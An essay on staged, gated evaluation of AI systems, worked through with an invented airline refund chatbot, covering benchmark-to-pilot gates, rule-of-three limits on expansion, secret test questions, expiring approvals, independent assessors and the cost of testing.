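Suppose an airline wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about refunds. The harm it is testing for is a false statement that a customer is not owed money. In this invented example, every stage finishes without one:

| Stage | What a pass permits | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 520 written questions | A red-team trial | On questions like these, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.6% | Customers who phrase their own questions will get correct answers |
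| Red-team trial by two testers over five days | A supervised pilot | These testers, with this access, could not draw out a false answer | Other people could not do so |
| Supervised pilot of 3,000 conversations | A limited number of unsupervised conversations | With customers like these, the upper limit is about 0.1% | The chatbot will do as well in another language or after a mass cancellation |

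A good benchmark result only allows the chatbot to move on to the next test. If it also allowed the airline to launch the chatbot, it would be a certificate in practice, even with a disclaimer. The airline should therefore record the result as "may enter a red-team trial" and avoid the word "passed". That wording would also look odd in an advertisement, so the result is less likely to be presented to customers as certification.

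Kaur proposes a similar discipline for published evaluations. For each kind of harm, the developer would fill in a form giving the threat model, the number of trials and harmful results, how the testers chose the prompts, and the claim the result supports. Developers could complete most of the form without new measurements. Kaur also wants them to register their decision criteria before testing, so that they cannot fit the criteria to the results.

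In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

The claim has to be specific because a test large enough to support one claim can be too small to support a similar one. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful responses gives a useful upper limit on one model's harm rate. But if a new version halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur calculates that testing each version on 520 prompts would detect the improvement only about 23% of the time, and that an 80% chance of detecting it would take nearly 3,700 prompts per version. A developer could therefore truthfully publish the upper limit and still have little basis for saying that the new version is safer.

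### Choosing and protecting the later tests

The red-team trial in the table should be able to catch errors that the benchmark misses, since a second test with the same weaknesses adds little. Evaluators can choose the stages by following a harm from the model's output to its effects, as Weidinger and colleagues do for misinformation. Testers can check from the output alone whether an answer is true, but they need studies of people to learn whether anyone believes it. To learn how far a false answer spreads, they have to examine the services and networks through which people share it.

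Some of the questions should stay secret until the test. Otherwise a model may have seen the answers in training, or a developer may fix the failures those questions expose without fixing similar ones. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such questions under controlled access, and that testers report how much better new kinds of attack work than familiar ones. A large gap suggests that the model has learned to recognise the familiar attacks.

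MLCommons separates practice from the official test. Anyone can practise offline with a set of prompts and an open-source evaluator, while MLCommons runs the official benchmark itself with a private evaluator.

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI, for example, discovered the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by having engineers read them. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set of questions and its results once the testers have retired it.

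### Keeping approvals up to date

An approval should apply to one version of the system and one kind of use. AILuminate grades some models alone and others as part of a complete product, and MLCommons advises readers to look at the grade for the configuration they use. If the airline replaces the underlying model, it should start again from the benchmark. If it only adds an instruction about a new baggage fee, rerunning the benchmark and checking a few hundred conversations may be enough. If it lets the chatbot pay refunds directly, it should run a new red-team trial even if the model is the same, because a successful attacker could now take money.

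The airline should write down which changes trigger which tests before it has a change to make, because a team in a hurry to ship an update will find it easy to believe that the update is minor.

Approvals should also expire even if the system hasn't changed. Attackers share new methods, customers start asking about other things, and a benchmark's answers leak. With an expiry date, somebody has to consider these changes. An undated "Good" looks valid forever, but a buyer can see when "approved until March 2026" has lapsed, which makes an old result harder to use as a seal of approval.

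Testers should revise their tests when a product harms people in use. The blinding of eye patients, for example, eventually led to a new standard for the liquids. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to a US database helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials issued a warning and adjusted the dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17, the most affected group. Reports to an FDA database also revealed that some medical devices worked less well for some racial groups, which informed new guidelines on who should take part in device trials.

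AI developers can do the same with ordinary problems. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that monitoring might show that a model's code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The developer could then add a test of whether people can read the code. This only helps with harms that someone notices and reports, so the airline needs an easy way for customers to complain.

### Who judges the gate

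Someone other than the developer should decide whether a system moves to the next stage. Kaur regards this as the only answer to the developer's conflict of interest, which better statistics cannot remove. Kaur's independent evaluator would mainly judge whether the test was good enough to support the claim, which takes less work than repeating every test. For example, the evaluator would check whether the test was large enough and its prompts resembled real use.

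Independent assessment is less useful if AI developers can choose their assessors, because they could pick lenient ones, as device manufacturers can with laboratories. A regulator or an industry pool could instead assign the assessors and collect the fees. For a low-risk product such as the refund chatbot, an outside assessor may be excessive. The airline's own customer-service department could decide whether the chatbot passes the gate, as long as the team that built it doesn't make that decision.

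### A gate for expanding use

The last row of the table permits "a limited number" of unsupervised conversations, and simple arithmetic can supply that number. By the rule of three, after n trials without harm the upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. If the next stage has N conversations, the expected number of harms at that limit is 3N/n. Suppose the airline can tolerate K expected harms in the next stage. Then:

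3N/n ≤ K, so N ≤ Kn/3

The pilot had 3,000 clean conversations. If the airline can tolerate ten false answers about refunds, because it can apologise and pay the customers what they are owed, the next stage can have up to 10 × 3,000 ÷ 3 = 10,000 conversations. If those are also clean, the airline can replace 3,000 with 10,000 in the formula, and the following stage can have about 33,000.

K is an average, so a result can exceed it by chance. If the true rate were exactly at the 0.1% limit, the stage of 10,000 conversations would produce ten false answers on average, but 16 or more about one time in 20.

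With K at 10, each clean stage can be about 3.3 times as large as the last. With K at 3, the stages cannot grow, and with a lower K each must be smaller than the last. Even then, the airline could expand by pooling the clean conversations from all its stages, provided the chatbot and its use had not changed.

A rule that stopped at the first error would reject many good chatbots. One that gives a false answer in every 10,000 conversations on average has only a 37% chance of a clean stage of 10,000, so the airline needs a version of the formula for stages with a few errors. The same statistical method gives these limits after 10,000 conversations, with K still at 10:

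| False answers found | Upper limit on the error rate | Largest next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 33,000 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 21,000 |
| 2 | 0.06% | 16,000 |
| 5 | 0.11% | 9,500 |

After five false answers, the next stage would have to be slightly smaller than the last. The airline should investigate every error regardless. If it then changes the chatbot, some of its evidence comes from a version it no longer uses.

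### What the formula assumes

The trials have to be independent. A snowstorm can produce a burst of nearly identical questions about the same cancelled flights, and a chatbot that answers one correctly will probably answer the rest correctly too. Suppose the 3,000 conversations came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within each group. The correction Kaur uses for similar prompts would reduce them to the equivalent of about 880 independent conversations. The next stage could then have only about 2,900 conversations, which is no expansion.

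The next stage also has to resemble the last one. Clean conversations with people booking holidays in English are weak evidence about conversations with business travellers writing in Portuguese. Similarly, the airline cannot use its 520 benchmark questions as n in the formula, because they are not a sample of what its customers will ask.

The reviewers' detection rate matters just as much. If they notice only half of the false answers, the upper limit doubles and the next stage shrinks from 10,000 conversations to 5,000. The airline can measure this rate by slipping conversations with known errors into the reviewers' queue, as a laboratory uses a positive control. Only reviewed conversations count towards n. If staff read a random 1,000 of the 10,000 and find nothing wrong, the next stage can have about 3,300 conversations instead of 33,000.

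The formula stops being useful for catastrophic harm. Nobody would accept ten expected catastrophes, so K has to be a small fraction. With K at one in 1,000 and 3,000 clean trials, the next stage could have only one conversation. A developer would need three billion clean conversations to justify a million more at that tolerance, and each would carry some of the risk the gate is supposed to control. The formula also assumes that later use will resemble earlier use, which is false when an attacker is looking for the one dangerous answer.

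Kaur wants developers to say so openly and to name the other evidence they rely on. That might include tests showing that the model lacks the necessary ability, or tight restrictions on what it can access.

### Cost, delay and the advantage to large firms

The most obvious objection is cost. Running a large benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but the later stages usually cost more because they need people. If reading one conversation takes two minutes, reviewing 10,000 takes about 330 hours, or two months of one person's working time.

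Weidinger and colleagues reply that finding a risk before release allows more thorough and cheaper remedies, and that evaluation in established fields costs more than AI developers are used to paying. Neither point proves that every stage is worth its price. The airline could reasonably stop reviewing every conversation once further errors would cost it less than the reviewers do. That reasoning works because the airline pays for wrong refund decisions, and it would be a poor argument if customers bore the loss.

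Delay can also do harm, especially when the product is useful. At 5,000 conversations a day, with every stage clean and K at 10, the airline would need about three and a half months to get from the pilot to a stage of more than a million conversations. That is tolerable for a refund chatbot, but if a tool catches doctors' mistakes, three months of restricted use could mean patients harmed by errors it would have prevented. The people who set K should count those patients. They could choose a higher K, or let the benefits of each stage offset its expected harms.

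Staged testing probably favours large firms. They can spread the fixed cost over more customers, and they gather evidence faster. A company with 100,000 conversations a day completes a stage of 10,000 in a few hours, while a start-up with 100 a day needs more than three months. The formula reduces this advantage slightly because it limits exposure rather than the right to sell. The start-up can serve its customers during those months, and it reaches the next gate only when it has enough customers to need the next stage.

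Shared resources, such as the free practice version of AILuminate, would help more. A public body could also run red-team trials for small developers or pay for them. Without such help, the rules for small firms could require fewer stages for products that can do little damage. An exemption based on size alone would be a mistake, because a small company can release a dangerous model.

### False reassurance from more stages

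Additional stages could make the original problem worse. A buyer may trust "passed all five stages of independent testing" more than "passed a benchmark", even if all five stages miss the same problems. Companies can also carry out every step without thinking about the results. Marks (2026) makes this point about a newer NIST draft in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, writing that completing a process is not the same as understanding the evaluation.

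This objection is partly right, and no arrangement of stages fully answers it. A scheme can at least withhold the number of stages passed and report the limits on use and the weakest result, as NIST did with the overall scores in its pilot examples.

The people who run the scheme should also publish what each stage catches. If a red-team trial has examined 50 systems and never stopped or changed one, the benchmark before it may be excellent, or the trial may be too weak to find anything. They can find out which by putting a few systems with known faults through the trial. If it misses those faults, they should replace it, because it raises buyers' confidence without providing evidence.
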